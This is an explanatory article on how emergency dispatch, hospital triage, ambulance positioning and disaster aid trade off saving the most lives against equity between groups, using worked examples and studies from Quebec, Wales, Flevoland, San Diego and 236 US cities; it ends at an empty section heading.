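# Equity and irreversible harm in algorithms for emergency dispatch, triage and disaster aid

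## How emergency response is rationed and how its harms are measured

Emergency dispatch, hospital triage and disaster aid are ways of deciding who gets help first when there is not enough for everyone at once. A dispatcher decides which caller gets the available ambulance, a triage nurse decides who sees a doctor next, and a relief agency decides which flooded household gets money. Most of these decisions follow a script of questions, a points score, a formula, or a model trained on past cases. All of these are algorithms in the broad sense, even a formula that a clerk works out by hand, but only the trained model is machine learning.

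People judge procedures for rationing emergency response by their efficiency and equity. Efficiency is the total benefit obtained from limited resources, measured, for example, by lives saved or average response time. Equity is how fairly benefits, delays and errors are distributed across people and places. Each can be measured in several ways, and the choice of measure often determines which policy looks best.

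### From the call to the relief money

When someone calls an emergency number, the first rationing decision is the call's priority code. In much of the English-speaking world, the dispatcher reads from a computer-based script called the Medical Priority Dispatch System (MPDS). *Performance measures of the medical priority dispatch system* (Nicoletta, Robitaille-Fortin and colleagues, 2025) describes its use in the region around Quebec City. The caller's answers lead to a number from 1 to 33 for the type of problem and a letter from A to E for its severity, so 6D means breathing problems with severe distress. Quebec then converts the code to its own scale, which runs from P0 for an immediate threat to life to P7 for problems such as a fall with a minor limb injury. A committee of experts sets the conversion table, and no machine learning is involved. Many European centres use criteria-based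 dispatch, which relies more on the dispatcher's experience. Copenhagen has added a machine-learning model that analyses the call and alerts the dispatcher to a likely cardiac arrest. *To explain or not to explain?* (Amann, Vetter and colleagues, 2022) explains that the dispatcher remains in charge.

The number of categories matters as well as the questions. Wales moved to five categories in December 2025, partly because its old amber category had grown to cover around 70% of demand. According to the Welsh Government's *New 999 call categories improve patient care and ambulance response* (2025), this left no way to distinguish a stroke or a broken hip from other amber calls, and some patients waited far too long.

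The call taker then decides whether to send an ambulance at once or queue the call, and which ambulance and crew to send. *Management and Visualization Tools for Emergency Medical Services* (2024) calls this choice the ambulance selection problem. *Selective Ambulance Dispatch Under Contextual Travel-Time Uncertainty* (2026) describes two common rules. Region-based dispatch assigns each address to a fixed territory, which requires only a map. Prediction-based dispatch sends the unit with the shortest predicted travel time, and that prediction can come from a learned model. Some services also send a second crew in parallel to the most serious calls.

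At the hospital, a nurse sorts arriving patients. Many emergency departments use the Emergency Severity Index, a five-level decision table with no machine learning. *Fairness in Healthcare Processes* (Andreswari, Fahrenkrog-Petersen and Mendling, 2026) describes the table. A patient who needs an immediate life-saving intervention is level 1, and one who is at high risk, confused or in severe pain is level 2. For everyone else, the level depends on how many hospital resources the nurse expects the patient to need: many (level 3), one (level 4) or none (level 5). If intensive care is full, doctors may have to choose who gets a ventilator, sometimes using a survival score.

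Meanwhile, the man's house has flooded, and weeks later the couple apply for relief money. An agency decides whether they qualify and how much they receive. It often uses a formula that relies on a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the one that matters. For example, the formula may use house value as a proxy for need. The error to watch for at this stage is exclusion error, which means denying aid to someone who meets the programme's own definition of need.

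### Under-triage and over-triage

Under-triage gives a case too low a priority for its true urgency. Over-triage gives a case too high a priority, which uses resources others may need. The under-triage rate is the share of truly urgent cases that the system rated non-urgent, and the over-triage rate is the share of truly non-urgent cases that it rated urgent, so the two rates have different denominators.

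Nicoletta and colleagues calculated under-triage and over-triage rates for 96,099 Quebec dispatches from the second halves of 2021, 2022 and 2023, treating the paramedics' assessment at the scene as correct. Under-triage was 5.4% and over-triage 75.7%. Dispatchers had assigned one of the two lowest priorities to 1,082 people whom paramedics found unstable or potentially unstable. Under-triage exceeded 10% for allergic reactions, diabetic problems, heart problems and overdoses. In June 2023 the expert committee raised the priority of 102 codes and lowered that of 24. Under-triage fell from 5.9% in 2021 to 4.7% in 2023, while over-triage rose from 75.5% to 77.7%.

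Scott, Clawson and colleagues (2025) replied for the body that maintains the MPDS in *Lumping disparate emergency dispatch priority levels together creates an assumption error*. They objected that the study had counted three quite different levels as "urgent", and added that a patient who turns out to be stable may still have been at high risk when the call came in. For example, they said that when a person over 35 has chest pain and no other symptom, an advanced crew should go without lights and sirens to examine the heart, whatever the crew finds.

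Addressing the complaint about lumping urgent levels together changes the results only somewhat. Nicoletta and colleagues had already recalculated their figures without P3, the most mixed of those levels, and over-triage was still 66.2%, with under-triage unchanged. The objection about risk at the time of the call is harder to answer. An over-triage rate compares a decision made over the phone with a fact nobody knew until the crew arrived, so a high rate alone does not show that the dispatcher should have acted differently.

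The American College of Surgeons recommends under-triage of 5–10% and over-triage of 30–50% for trauma patients in the field, but *Prehospital triage accuracy in a criteria based dispatch centre* notes that there is no such consensus for medical dispatch. It found 4.6% under-triage and 78% over-triage at a Swiss centre. High over-triage does not guarantee low under-triage. *The accuracy of medical dispatch*, a systematic review, cites a helicopter service with 44% over-triage and 20% under-triage. Raising priorities across the board, as Quebec mostly did, reduces under-triage but increases over-triage; reducing both requires better information about the patient. Language models show the same trade-off. In *AcuityBench* (2026), a test of how well they judge medical urgency, Gemini 2.5 Pro had the lowest under-triage but relatively high over-triage, while GPT-5-mini had the lowest over-triage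 but missed more urgent cases.

### What a service can aim for

Error rates describe individual ratings, so planners need an objective to compare whole policies, such as two possible sites for an ambulance station. Three objectives are in common use.

**Average response time** is the mean time between the emergency call and the crew reaching the patient. It includes the time spent handling the call, driving, and getting from the street to the right floor of a building.

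**Coverage** is the share of calls or people that a crew can reach within a set time. According to *Ambulance Location for Maximum Survival* (Erkut, Ingolfsson and Erdoğan, 2007), perhaps the most common standard is to reach 90% of urgent calls within eight minutes. Coverage is easy to explain and compute, but under this standard a one-minute response counts the same as a seven-minute response.

**Expected survival** is the number of patients likely to live. Calculating it requires a survival curve, which shows how the chance of survival changes with the delay before treatment. The curve is steep for cardiac arrest. *Selective Ambulance Dispatch* uses one model in which survival falls from about 49% with immediate resuscitation to about 22% after four minutes.

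Wales recently moved from a response-time target to a measure of patient outcomes. The eight-minute target dated from 1974, and the Welsh Government's *Changes to ambulance response to focus on saving more lives* faults it for counting a late arrival as a failure even if the patient lived and an on-time arrival as a success even if the patient died. Since July 2025 the main measure for cardiac and respiratory arrests has been the share of people whose heartbeat returns and lasts until they reach hospital. Among patients whom crews tried to resuscitate, that share was 21.4% in the first month, according to BBC News' *Ambulance trial sees 814 calls in most urgent category*, and 22.5% in a later month, according to Nation.Cymru. The new measure is much closer to what matters, but it is still a proxy for survival. When the government announced the change, fewer than 5% of people who had a cardiac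 arrest outside hospital in Wales survived.

Equity needs its own measures, and four recur in this field:

- The **gap between groups** is the difference in some outcome, such as survival or waiting time, between two groups or places.
- The **outcome of the worst-off** is the level reached by whichever group fares worst, regardless of how the others do.
- The **group error gap** is the difference between groups in how often a system makes a given kind of error, for instance under-triage.
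- A **minimum guarantee** is a floor that applies to everyone, such as a crew within a stated number of minutes.

A small example from Erkut and colleagues shows how far these measures can diverge. Two towns lie 18 minutes apart. The larger produces ten cardiac arrests for every one in the smaller, and there is money for a single station, which can go in the larger town or exactly halfway between them. In the original the chance of survival falls as e^(−t), which is far too steep for real patients. A more realistic curve, which Erkut and colleagues take from a study of Tucson and King County, gives a survival chance of 1/(1 + e^(−0.260 + 0.245t)) if resuscitation and defibrillation both begin t minutes after the collapse, when the ambulance arrives. The results then look like this:

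| Measure | Station halfway | Station in the larger town | Better site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average response time | 9 minutes | 1.6 minutes | Larger town |
| Coverage within 9 minutes | 100% | 91% | Halfway |
| Expected survivors out of 11 | 1.4 | 5.7 | Larger town |
| Gap in survival between the towns | 0 points | 55 points | Halfway |
| Survival in the worse-off town | 12.5% | 1.6% | Halfway |
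| Guarantee of 9 minutes for everyone | Met | Not met | Halfway |

In this example, coverage, which planners usually treat as a measure of efficiency, favors the same choice as the equity measures, not the one that saves the most lives. The price of fairness, the share of total benefit given up to satisfy an equity requirement, is about three quarters of the survivors. Erkut and colleagues call the example pathological, and real choices are rarely so stark. But equity and survival do conflict in practice, because saving a life usually takes more resources where people live far apart. Most of the North American standards they found explicitly allow for this, with targets of reaching 90% of calls within 9 minutes in cities, 15 in rural areas and 30 in wilderness.

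Equity measures can also disagree with one another. Suppose that under one policy 30% of patients survive in each of two districts, while under another 60% survive in the first district and 40% in the second. The first policy scores better on the gap between groups, but the second scores better on the outcome of the worst-off group, and everyone in both districts has good reason to prefer it. Measuring the gap in error rates between groups has the same weakness. A triage script that misses 10% of emergencies in every group has no gap, but it is worse for everybody than one that misses 4% in one group and 8% in another.

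*Sequential Fair Allocation and Routing in Nonprofit Operations* (2026) compared policies over 6,624 simulated instances and found that better scores on a "max-min" objective, which aims to make the worst result as good as possible, did not necessarily improve separate measures of fairness. *Fairness over time in dynamic resource allocation with an application in Healthcare* (2021) looks for ambulance plans in which the same people are not always at a disadvantage, which cannot be judged from a single day.

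Even a simple gap between groups takes care to measure. Andreswari and colleagues compared what happened to emergency patients at a Boston hospital by race, age, sex, language and insurance. With 413,893 visits, almost any difference is statistically significant, so they judged disparities mainly by size.

### When to send help

Irreversible harm is a loss that later correction or payment cannot undo, such as death, brain damage or permanent displacement. In cardiac arrest, the clearest case, every minute without chest compressions lowers the chance of resuscitation and sharply raises the risk of lasting damage, as Amann and colleagues note, and after fifteen minutes survival is unlikely. An agency that wrongly refuses a grant can pay it on appeal, if the family has not already lost its home for good, though an appeal cannot help a patient whose ambulance did not come. So caution has to be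 built into the rule beforehand, and a short calculation shows how much caution a given set of losses justifies.

Let p be the estimated probability that a call is a true emergency. Missing an emergency costs L, a needless dispatch costs C, and in this simple version correct decisions cost nothing. If the service sends help, the dispatch is needless with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost is (1 − p)C. If it does not, the expected cost is pL. Sending is better when pL is greater than (1 − p)C, which rearranges to:

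p > C / (C + L)

The right-hand side is the alert threshold, the estimated probability above which a system raises an alarm or sends help. If a missed emergency is a hundred times as bad as a needless dispatch (L = 100C), the threshold is 1/101, or about 1%.

*The threshold model revisited* traces the reasoning behind dispatch thresholds to Pauker and Kassirer, who asked at what probability of disease a doctor should be indifferent between treating and not treating. A threshold also implies how much worse one kind of error is than the other. *Extensions to decision curve analysis* gives the example of a man who would accept a biopsy at a 20% risk of prostate cancer but not below, which means he regards a missed cancer as four times as harmful as an unnecessary biopsy. Similarly, a dispatch centre that sends ambulances only when the probability of an emergency is above 5% is treating a missed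 emergency as 19 times as bad as a wasted trip, whether or not anyone there chose that ratio.

The formula does not always give a low threshold. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026) applies it to the decision whether to keep a donated kidney in the normal sequence of offers. The paper treats wrongly taking a kidney out of sequence as half as bad as wrongly leaving it in, so the threshold for leaving it in is two thirds.

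With a threshold of 1%, about 99 of every 100 dispatches that only just qualify will prove needless even when the rule works as intended. Quebec's over-triage figure is therefore not a simple failure rate. To interpret it, one would need to know whether the stable patients had seemed risky enough on the phone to justify a dispatch, given the true values of L and C.

The value of L is not obvious, because many missed emergencies end well. *Dispatch guideline adherence and response interval*, a Norwegian study, cites research on patients who died the same day as a call that was not rated acute. The researchers judged none of the deaths definitely preventable and 12% potentially preventable. L should therefore be the average loss that a prompt dispatch would avert, which is smaller than the value of a life but still very large.

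C also depends on how many ambulances are free. At quiet times, a needless dispatch costs fuel and wages and creates some risk on the road. When few ambulances are free, it can also leave a dying patient waiting. *Partial VOROS* (2025) makes the equivalent point about alarms on hospital wards, where the cost of a false alarm should include what staff could otherwise have done with their time.

Invented numbers show the size of the effect. Suppose that L, the harm of failing to send an ambulance at once to a true emergency, is 100, and that C, the harm of a wasted trip, is ordinarily 1. An ambulance should then go at once to any caller whose chance of a true emergency is above about 1%. If a wasted trip also has a 1 in 20 chance of delaying another patient, with a harm of 100, C rises to 6 and the threshold to 5.7%. At a 1 in 5 chance, C is 21 and the threshold is about 17%. These last two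 thresholds should be slightly higher, because a necessary dispatch also ties up a vehicle. A caller with a 3% chance of a true emergency should therefore get an ambulance at once in the first situation, but in the other two should wait in the queue or talk to a nurse while the vehicle stays free.

"Always err on the side of sending" is sound advice while ambulances are plentiful. It fails when they run short, because anyone harmed by a needless dispatch is then likely to be another patient. That harm is also hard to see, since a missed emergency leaves a recording of the call and a family with a complaint, while a death that follows from a needless dispatch across town is recorded as a slow response.

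McLay and Mayorga (2013), in *A model for optimally dispatching ambulances to emergency calls with classification errors*, consider both current and future callers when choosing which ambulance to send. Their model allows for dispatchers misjudging some priorities, and maximises long-run coverage of the patients who are truly high-risk.

Different actions should also have different probability thresholds. Asking the caller an extra question takes a few seconds, so a dispatcher can reasonably do it at a much lower probability than would justify committing the last free ambulance.

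### Three meanings of "vulnerable"

Policies often promise to protect "the vulnerable", and the word covers at least three situations that call for different remedies.

Some people are harmed more by each minute of delay. A patient in cardiac arrest is the extreme case, but age and circumstances matter too. Scott and colleagues describe an 82-year-old woman with a possible broken hip. The MPDS has separate codes for how long she has been on the floor, because the danger of muscle damage from pressure grows with time. Her L in the formula is larger, so efficiency alone is enough reason to send her help at a lower probability than would be required for others.

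Other people are less able to make their need understood, perhaps because they speak another language, are confused, or depend on a relative who does not recognise what is happening. The Norwegian study cites Italian research on calls that dispatchers first coded as non-urgent but that ended in death. Most came from next of kin who reported symptoms that did not sound life-threatening. The calls were also shorter, and dispatchers collected too little vital information. In such cases, the estimated risk p is too low for a patient whose true risk is high. Interpreters and better questions address this error directly, whereas lowering the threshold for everyone would be wasteful. The group error gap is the measure most likely to reveal the problem.

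Emergency services have historically underserved some people because of where governments put stations and hospitals or how they spent money. Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Literature Review on Equity and Technology in HCI and Fairness*, reviewed 202 papers and found that only 27% defined equity. The definitions were need-based, contribution-based or equality-based. A need-based definition directs more to people who start with less, while an equality-based one gives everybody the same, so the two lead to opposite recommendations for a neglected district. A history of underservice need not change p or L for any particular call, but it supports a claim, based on justice, about where resources should be before calls come in.

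The same person is often vulnerable in all three ways, but a service that deals with one kind of vulnerability does not necessarily deal with the others. An ambulance system can respond very well to cardiac arrest and still misunderstand callers who speak another language.

### The ethical views at stake

The measures reflect three views about who should come first. The first aims to save the most lives, which corresponds to measuring expected survival. The second gives priority to the worst-off. *Balancing Fairness and Efficiency in an Optimization Model* (2020) takes its version from the philosopher John Rawls, which is to make the worst-off as well off as possible, then the second worst-off, and so on. The third holds that no patient has a stronger claim to live than another, so everyone should get an equal chance, by lottery if necessary. Andreswari and colleagues mention lotteries as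 an option among patients in similar condition, where choosing at random would lead to few additional deaths.

*Endogenous Inequality Aversion* (Echenique, Mekonnen and Yenmez, 2026) uses one ventilator and two patients to show the conflict between saving the most lives and giving priority to the worst-off. The weaker patient might have a 20% chance of surviving without the ventilator and the stronger 40%, with the ventilator doubling either chance. Giving it to the stronger patient saves the most lives on average, with 1.0 expected survivors (80% plus 20%). Giving it to the weaker patient lowers that to 0.8, but neither patient's chance of survival is then below 40%. A coin toss yields 0.9 on average.

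Hospitals often put the sickest patients first in normal times, but official crisis standards shift towards those most likely to survive, as Echenique and colleagues recount. Their model reproduces this shift. As ventilators become scarcer or the share of frail patients grows, the best policy switches at a tipping point from favouring the most vulnerable patients to favouring the strongest. The switch follows from an assumption that inequality is more tolerable when survival is at stake than in times of plenty. Echenique and colleagues also work out the opposite assumption, that the worst-off deserve more weight in a crisis, which is just as consistent.

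## Where ambulances wait and which one is sent

When an ambulance service decides where its vehicles will wait for calls, it has to choose between saving the most lives and protecting the worst-off. Early services gave each vehicle a permanent station. According to Trajectory Magazine's *Enabling Rapid Response*, calls grew faster than budgets in the 1980s, and services began moving idle ambulances to match how demand varied over time.

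In *A Realistic Discrete Event Simulation model for Ambulance Location and Deployment*, De Santis, Iannazzo and colleagues (2026) simulated the ambulance service around Rieti in central Italy. They say that planners often choose base sites by general guidelines or administrative convenience, without studying where calls come from. Planners could not compare all the alternatives by hand, since there are 817,190 ways to spread fourteen identical ambulances over ten bases.

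### How the software chooses a position

Positioning software needs a forecast of where calls will come from, a table of travel times, an objective and a list of constraints. The Dutch ambulance service GGD Flevoland tested such a system in 2015 and then kept it. Van Buuren, Jagtenberg and colleagues (2018), in *Ambulance Dispatch Center Pilots Proactive Relocation Policies to Enhance Effectiveness*, describe how it works:

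- **Demand.** The software divides the region into postcodes of about 4,000 inhabitants each and assumes that calls are proportional to population.
- **Travel times.** A table gives the driving time from every base to every postcode, and navigation software supplies the times for vehicles already on the road.
- **Objective.** One of the two versions tested maximises coverage within 15 minutes. The other minimises a penalty that depends on how far each postcode is from its closest free ambulance.
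- **Constraints.** Ambulances can wait only at existing bases, no more than two may move at once, and nobody may wake a crew that is entitled to sleep except for an emergency.

None of this involves machine learning. The demand forecast is a crude proxy for actual demand. A postcode with many elderly residents probably produces more calls than others with the same population. If so, the software keeps too few ambulances near it.

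The coverage calculation allows for ambulances being busy. Suppose each one is busy a fraction q of the time, independently of the others, and k of them are close enough to a postcode with a share d of all demand. At least one is free with probability 1 − q^k, so the expected covered demand is d(1 − q^k). Adding the kth ambulance therefore increases coverage by:

d(1 − q)q^(k−1)

When an ambulance becomes free, the software adds up this gain over all postcodes for each possible base and recommends the base with the largest total. An arrow on the dispatcher's screen shows the recommendation, and the dispatcher decides whether to follow it.

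If q is 0.3, the first ambulance near a town covers 70% of its demand, the second adds 21% and the third adds 6.3%. A town with more than 3.3 times the demand of a distant village will therefore get a second ambulance before the village gets its first. This disparity results from counting every call equally, even if nobody intends it.

An agency that wants a different result has to write it into the model. The model in *Ambulance Allocation for Patient-Centered Care* (Stratman, Boutilier and Albert, 2025) mainly aims to treat more patients without taking them to an emergency department, but it lets the agency add constraints, such as a coverage target, a limit on average response time or an equity requirement.

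### The closest ambulance or cover for the next call

The simplest rule is to send the closest free ambulance. This is quick and easy to defend to the caller, but it doesn't account for later calls. Suppose someone with a twisted ankle is 4 minutes from an ambulance in the north and 7 minutes from one in the south. The northern ambulance is the only one near a neighbouring town, while the south has another to spare. Sending the southern ambulance makes the caller wait 3 minutes longer but keeps the town covered. If the caller were in cardiac arrest, the northern ambulance should go, even though that would leave the town without one nearby.

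Guigues, Kleywegt and Nascimento (2026), in *Policies for the Operation of an Ambulance Fleet under Uncertainty*, describe a rule of this kind that Andersson and Värbrand proposed in 2007. It gives each zone a preparedness score:

preparedness = (1/λ) × (γ₁/t₁ + γ₂/t₂ + …)

Here λ is the zone's demand, t₁ is the travel time of the closest free ambulance, t₂ that of the next closest, and so on. The weights γ are smaller for ambulances further away, which are less likely to be sent. The dispatcher always sends the closest ambulance to the most urgent calls. For other calls, the dispatcher considers every ambulance that can arrive within a time limit and sends the one whose departure leaves the least prepared zone as well prepared as possible.

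Because the rule divides by demand, it protects the worst-off place less than it appears to. If only the closest ambulance counts, a village with a tenth of a town's demand gets the same score when its ambulance is ten times as far away. The rule also relies on the priority code, so a caller whose emergency the dispatcher has under-triaged may get a more distant ambulance as well as a lower priority.

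In the simulations that Guigues and colleagues review, rules that look ahead generally did better than sending the closest ambulance. The most detailed models take too long to run during a call, so the researchers propose a faster measure of preparedness. On data from a large city, using this measure left the fleet more evenly available than existing policies did.

San Diego's experience shows that holding fire crews back to preserve cover can delay the first arrival at an emergency. The city's software uses vehicle locations to find the nearest available unit. Until 2018, dispatchers sent an ambulance and a fire crew together to medical emergencies, because fire crews usually arrive first. Dispatchers now generally send the ambulance at once and hold the fire crew until triage is finished, unless the call taker recognises the need sooner. In the city's 2018 trial, fire units went to 33%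 fewer medical incidents, and the added delay for acute emergencies was 5 seconds. The San Diego Office of the City Auditor's *2026 High Risk Re-Review* (2026) puts the delay at 58 seconds for the most severe emergencies, with the first unit arriving after an average of 6 minutes 24 seconds instead of 5 minutes 26 seconds. The fire department's analysis found a delay of 56 seconds.

Whether this is a good trade depends on how often keeping a fire crew free lets it reach another critical patient sooner. That benefit is spread over future callers and is harder to measure than the delay. But if the true delay is nearly a minute, the city needs a new justification for a policy it adopted on an estimate of 5 seconds.

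### What agencies report

Flevoland has the clearest results. Earlier in 2015, crews reached 94.4% of urgent calls within 15 minutes. During the twelve weeks of the pilot that van Buuren and colleagues evaluated, they reached between 96.0% and 97.3%, and the service met the legal requirement of 95% for the first time that year. That is about 60 fewer late arrivals over about 2,565 urgent calls. At first the software moved ambulances more often than dispatchers had, and crews complained. The team then set it to skip moves with little benefit, and relocations became less frequent than before the software was used.

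The improvement is too large to be chance, and it came while urgent calls were increasing. But the pilot had no comparison region and ran only from September to December, so the season or the extra attention may explain part of the improvement.

New routing strategies in New York cut the journey to hospital by 1 minute 24 seconds for about one in ten ambulance responses, according to Columbia University's *Columbia and FDNY Work to Improve Emergency Response Across NYC* (2026). The university and the fire department are still developing software to help assign ambulances to calls and an AI-based simulation for testing changes before they are introduced. UT Austin's *An Algorithm for EMS Response* describes a project with the Austin-Travis County ambulance service to position vehicles as demand changes from day to day. NEMSIS's *A Legal Perspective on the Use of AI in EMS* (2026), a set of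 training slides, lists recommending which unit to send and predicting where to place vehicles among current uses of AI.

Simulated gains deserve more caution than measured ones. De Santis and colleagues cite a review in which 66% of ambulance location studies ignored telephone triage time or set it to zero, and 78% ignored the time a crew needs to get moving. Their own tests showed that such omissions can make relocating ambulances look much more effective than it is.

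### Two towns and one base

An invented example shows who gains and who loses. Town A has 900 cardiac arrests a year and town B has 100. The towns are 12 minutes apart, and local driving adds 4 minutes to every journey. The chance of survival after t minutes is 0.5 − 0.04t, with a minimum of zero. In the first version of the example, an ambulance is always available.

| Where ambulances wait | Minutes to A | Minutes to B | Survivors in A | Survivors in B | Total |
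|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One base in A | 4 | 16 | 306 | 0 | 306 |
| One base 3.5 minutes from A | 7.5 | 12.5 | 180 | 0 | 180 |
| One base midway | 10 | 10 | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| A base in each town | 4 | 4 | 306 | 34 | 340 |

With a single base, placing it in A saves the most lives, but everyone in B dies. If the law requires equal response times, the base must go midway between A and B, and the number of survivors falls by 67%, from 306 to 100. Moving the base midway saves ten people in B, but 216 more people die in A. To prefer the midway base based on survival alone, a planner would have to value a life saved in B more than 21 times as much as one in A.

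The number of lives lost by imposing a requirement depends on the requirement. Requiring a base in each town loses no lives if there is money for two bases, because the total rises to 340.

Levelling down means narrowing a gap by making the better-off worse off without improving anything for the worse-off. The base 3.5 minutes from A does this. It causes 126 more deaths in A without saving anyone in B, because 12.5 minutes is still too late there. Yet an equity report based on response times would show great progress, since the gap falls from 12 minutes to 5. The midway base is not a pure case of levelling down, because ten people in B benefit.

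The example also shows that capacity can limit response times however good the software is. The two towns' response times add up to 20 minutes wherever a single base stands between them, but adding a second base can reduce that total.

The conflict remains as the service adds ambulances, however, because each time the budget grows someone has to decide whether B should wait. Suppose A has one ambulance and, as in the earlier calculation, each ambulance is busy 30% of the time. A second ambulance in A would save about 64 more people a year (21% of 306), while a first in B would save about 24 (70% of 34). A service that only maximises survival would therefore put the second ambulance in A. The third would go to B, because a third in A would save only about 19 more people a year.

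### When no dispatch rule can meet the standard

*Structural Ethical Infeasibility in AI-Enabled Infrastructure Systems* (2026) turns the point about capacity into a method for finding out why a service fails an equity requirement. Its example is an invented city of 280,000 people with eight zones and three ambulance depots, in the north, the centre and the south-west. The two southernmost zones are 9 and 11 minutes from the nearest depot, which exceeds the 8-minute standard.

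There are 6,561 ways to assign the zones to depots, and none meets the standard. The analysis then searches for the smallest set of constraints that cannot all hold at once. If that set contains only fairness rules, the rules contradict each other and someone has to revise them. If it contains a restriction in the software, such as a fixed assignment of zones, the software can change. In this case it contains the 8-minute standard and the travel times from the three depots to the two southern zones, so the city needs another depot. An analyst still has to judge which constraints are physical and which are choices, and the paper recommends recording that judgement so that others can contest it.

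A second requirement limits the gap in average response time between majority, Black and Hispanic residents to 2 minutes. Sending every call to the nearest depot gives an average response time of 5.25 minutes and a largest gap of 2.35 minutes. The fastest plan that meets the limit has an average of 5.79 minutes and a largest gap of 1.78 minutes, but every group waits longer than under the nearest-depot plan. The average wait rises by 0.79 minutes for majority residents, 0.23 for Black residents and 0.27 for Hispanic residents. The smallest possible gap is 0.02 minutes, but reaching it raises the overall average to 9.18 minutes.

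Under the nearest-depot plan, every zone gets the fastest response that the depots allow, so reassigning a zone can only slow its response. A fourth depot in the south reduces the average response time to 4.07 minutes, brings every group's average below 4.4 minutes and meets the 8-minute standard in every zone.

The argument is sound for this city, but the city is unusually simple, with depots that never run out of ambulances. Where ambulances are often busy, sending the nearest one first does not guarantee everyone the best possible response, and better positioning may help a badly served district without new money. Flevoland improved its results with nearly the same number of ambulances. The model also leaves out the cost of the new depot and what else the money could have bought.

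A claim that a service lacks stations therefore needs checking. San Diego's fire department usually blamed its late arrivals on too few stations. The San Diego Office of the City Auditor agreed that this was one factor but found that slow departures mattered more. Crews took an average of 2 minutes 54 seconds to leave the station, against a standard of 90 seconds by day and two minutes at night. The Sacramento Office of the City Auditor's *Audit of Emergency Medical Services* (2026) found that delays at hospitals still strained emergency crews. Faster departures and hospital handovers add capacity, as a new vehicle does, and may well cost less.

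### Formerly redlined districts in 236 US cities

In real cities, decades of public decisions produced the stations that the software takes as given. In the 1930s a US federal body, the Home Owners' Loan Corporation, graded urban neighbourhoods from A ("best") to D ("hazardous") as a guide to mortgage lending. Neighbourhoods with Black residents often received a D, shown in red on the maps, and lenders frequently refused mortgages there, a practice that became known as redlining.

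In *Rapid Access to Emergency Medical Services Within Historically Redlined Areas*, Berry, Obiajulu and colleagues (2025) compared these maps with the current locations of ambulance, fire and rescue stations in 236 cities. They used past traffic speeds to estimate whether each small census area had a station within five minutes' drive. Of the 41.4 million people living in graded areas, 2.2 million had no station that close.

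In D areas, 7.06% of people lacked rapid access, compared with 4.36% in A areas, an odds ratio of 1.67. The difference is 27 people per thousand. The odds ratio ranged from 1.09 in the South to 2.99 around the Great Lakes.

The data show a difference in access, but they do not show that redlining caused it, because the comparison does not adjust for other differences between the areas. Access also does not worsen steadily from grade to grade, since 5.23% of people in B areas lacked it but only 4.52% in C areas, almost the same as in A areas. The study modelled journeys and did not measure real responses, which also depend on whether the ambulance is free, so the true gap could be larger or smaller. An accompanying commentary, *Inequities in Rapid Access to Emergency Medical Services Within Historically Redlined Areas* (Tung, Peek and Zakrison, 2025), describes the result as longer response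 times in D areas, which goes further than the evidence.

Tung and colleagues suggest that disparities are small in the West partly because some cities allocate resources by population density, and redlined neighbourhoods are often dense. Among the places without rapid access, those in D areas had about 15,300 people per square kilometre and those in A areas about 7,500. A new station in a dense, unserved district can reach many people quickly, so a planner who cared only about coverage might also choose it. Some historical neglect may therefore be correctable with little loss of efficiency, or may even have been inefficient all along. Equity and efficiency are more likely to conflict in cases like the two-town example, where the neglected place is small and remote.

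### A simulated earthquake in Memphis

After a disaster, ambulances are so scarce that most of the injured will not get one in time under any dispatch rule. In the conference poster *Equity-Aware Ambulance Dispatch after Earthquakes*, Sen Gupta, Saad and colleagues simulated the first twelve hours after a magnitude 7.7 earthquake in Shelby County, Tennessee, which includes Memphis. The simulated earthquake leaves 3,618 casualties in 201 zones, with eight hospitals working.

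When ambulances were sent to the nearest casualties, 79 of the 201 zones had fewer than 1% of their casualties transported. The alternative was a linear programme, a standard optimisation method that uses no machine learning. It maximises the number of people transported, weighted by their chance of survival, but for equity it must transport at least about 18% of the casualties in every zone.

| Measure | Nearest first | First come, first served | Optimised with a floor |
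|---|---|---|---|
| Casualties treated | 28.3% | 28.8% | 29.4% |
| Service in the worst-off zone | 0.01% | 4.4% | 17.4% |
| Survival score per patient | 5.03 | 3.77 | 5.09 |

Compared with nearest-first dispatch, the floor prevented any zone from being left with almost no service, without any apparent loss. But the number of zones where fewer than 20% of casualties got transport rose from 95 to 100. Half the county ended up at or near the floor, so the guarantee gave many zones a small share of a service that remained very scarce.

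Sen Gupta and colleagues' conclusion that the equity constraint itself improves survival does not follow, because adding a constraint to an optimisation can never raise the best achievable value of its objective. The gain over nearest-first dispatch must come from optimising, and the constraint may have reduced it. Measuring that reduction would require running the same programme without the constraint, and the poster gives no such result. It does show that nearest-first dispatch can be inefficient enough for a planner to protect every zone and still treat slightly more people. The smaller differences also warrant caution, since the poster claims a 2.0% gain in survival score but its table implies 1.2%.

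### Should equity be a constraint?

The argument for equity constraints starts from the fact that the average response time can improve while some districts get slower service. DRJ's *Why Emergency Management’s AI Adoption Needs Equity Auditing Requirements* describes a hypothetical county where an AI system shortens the average response time but lengthens it in a low-income district that already had slower responses than the rest. The agency reports a success, and nobody is required to look further. An equity constraint would have stopped the system from improving the average by making that district wait longer.

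A constraint can also be defended on grounds of justice. Residents of a remote or neglected district pay for the service too, but an objective that counts every call equally may send each new ambulance to other districts first. If past governments put the stations in the wrong places, optimising around those stations perpetuates the mistake. Even when the service cannot meet a constraint, the failure shows which district needs a station and how close that station must be.

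The reply is that unless capacity grows, people die because of the constraint. The two-town example shows how many, and the eight-zone city shows that a rule can leave every group worse off, including those it is meant to help. This is a strong objection to requiring equal response times, but a much weaker one to a minimum guarantee. A service can meet a guarantee by improving the worst results, and has no reason to slow other responses just to make the figures equal. A guarantee can still be ruinous if it is too ambitious, as the 10-minute guarantee is for the two towns with one base.

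An agency can therefore calculate what it would give up under each of several possible floors before adopting one, and publish the change for each group as well as the gap between them. *Structural Ethical Infeasibility in AI-Enabled Infrastructure Systems* recommends reporting each group's change because a narrower gap alone doesn't show whether one group was helped or another was slowed. The agency must also decide who the constraint protects. *A Dispatching Model for Server-to-Customer Systems That Balances Efficiency and Equity* compares four kinds of constraint, two for fairness to patients and two for fairness to ambulance crews.

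Adding capacity where need is greatest avoids much of the problem. In late 2017 Boston created a team, Squad 80, for calls from passers-by worried about someone in the street, often a person who was homeless or using drugs. The team drives an ordinary SUV and can connect patients with social services, but it cannot take them to hospital. Brennan, Dyer and colleagues (2023), in *The policy case for designating EMS teams for vulnerable patient populations*, found that it arrived faster than ambulances did at similar calls elsewhere and that fewer patients went to emergency departments. This saved ambulance time across the city. The comparison was observational, and part of the advantage comes from working in a small area, but the team seems to have left more ambulances for everyone else.

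### Audits by neighbourhood

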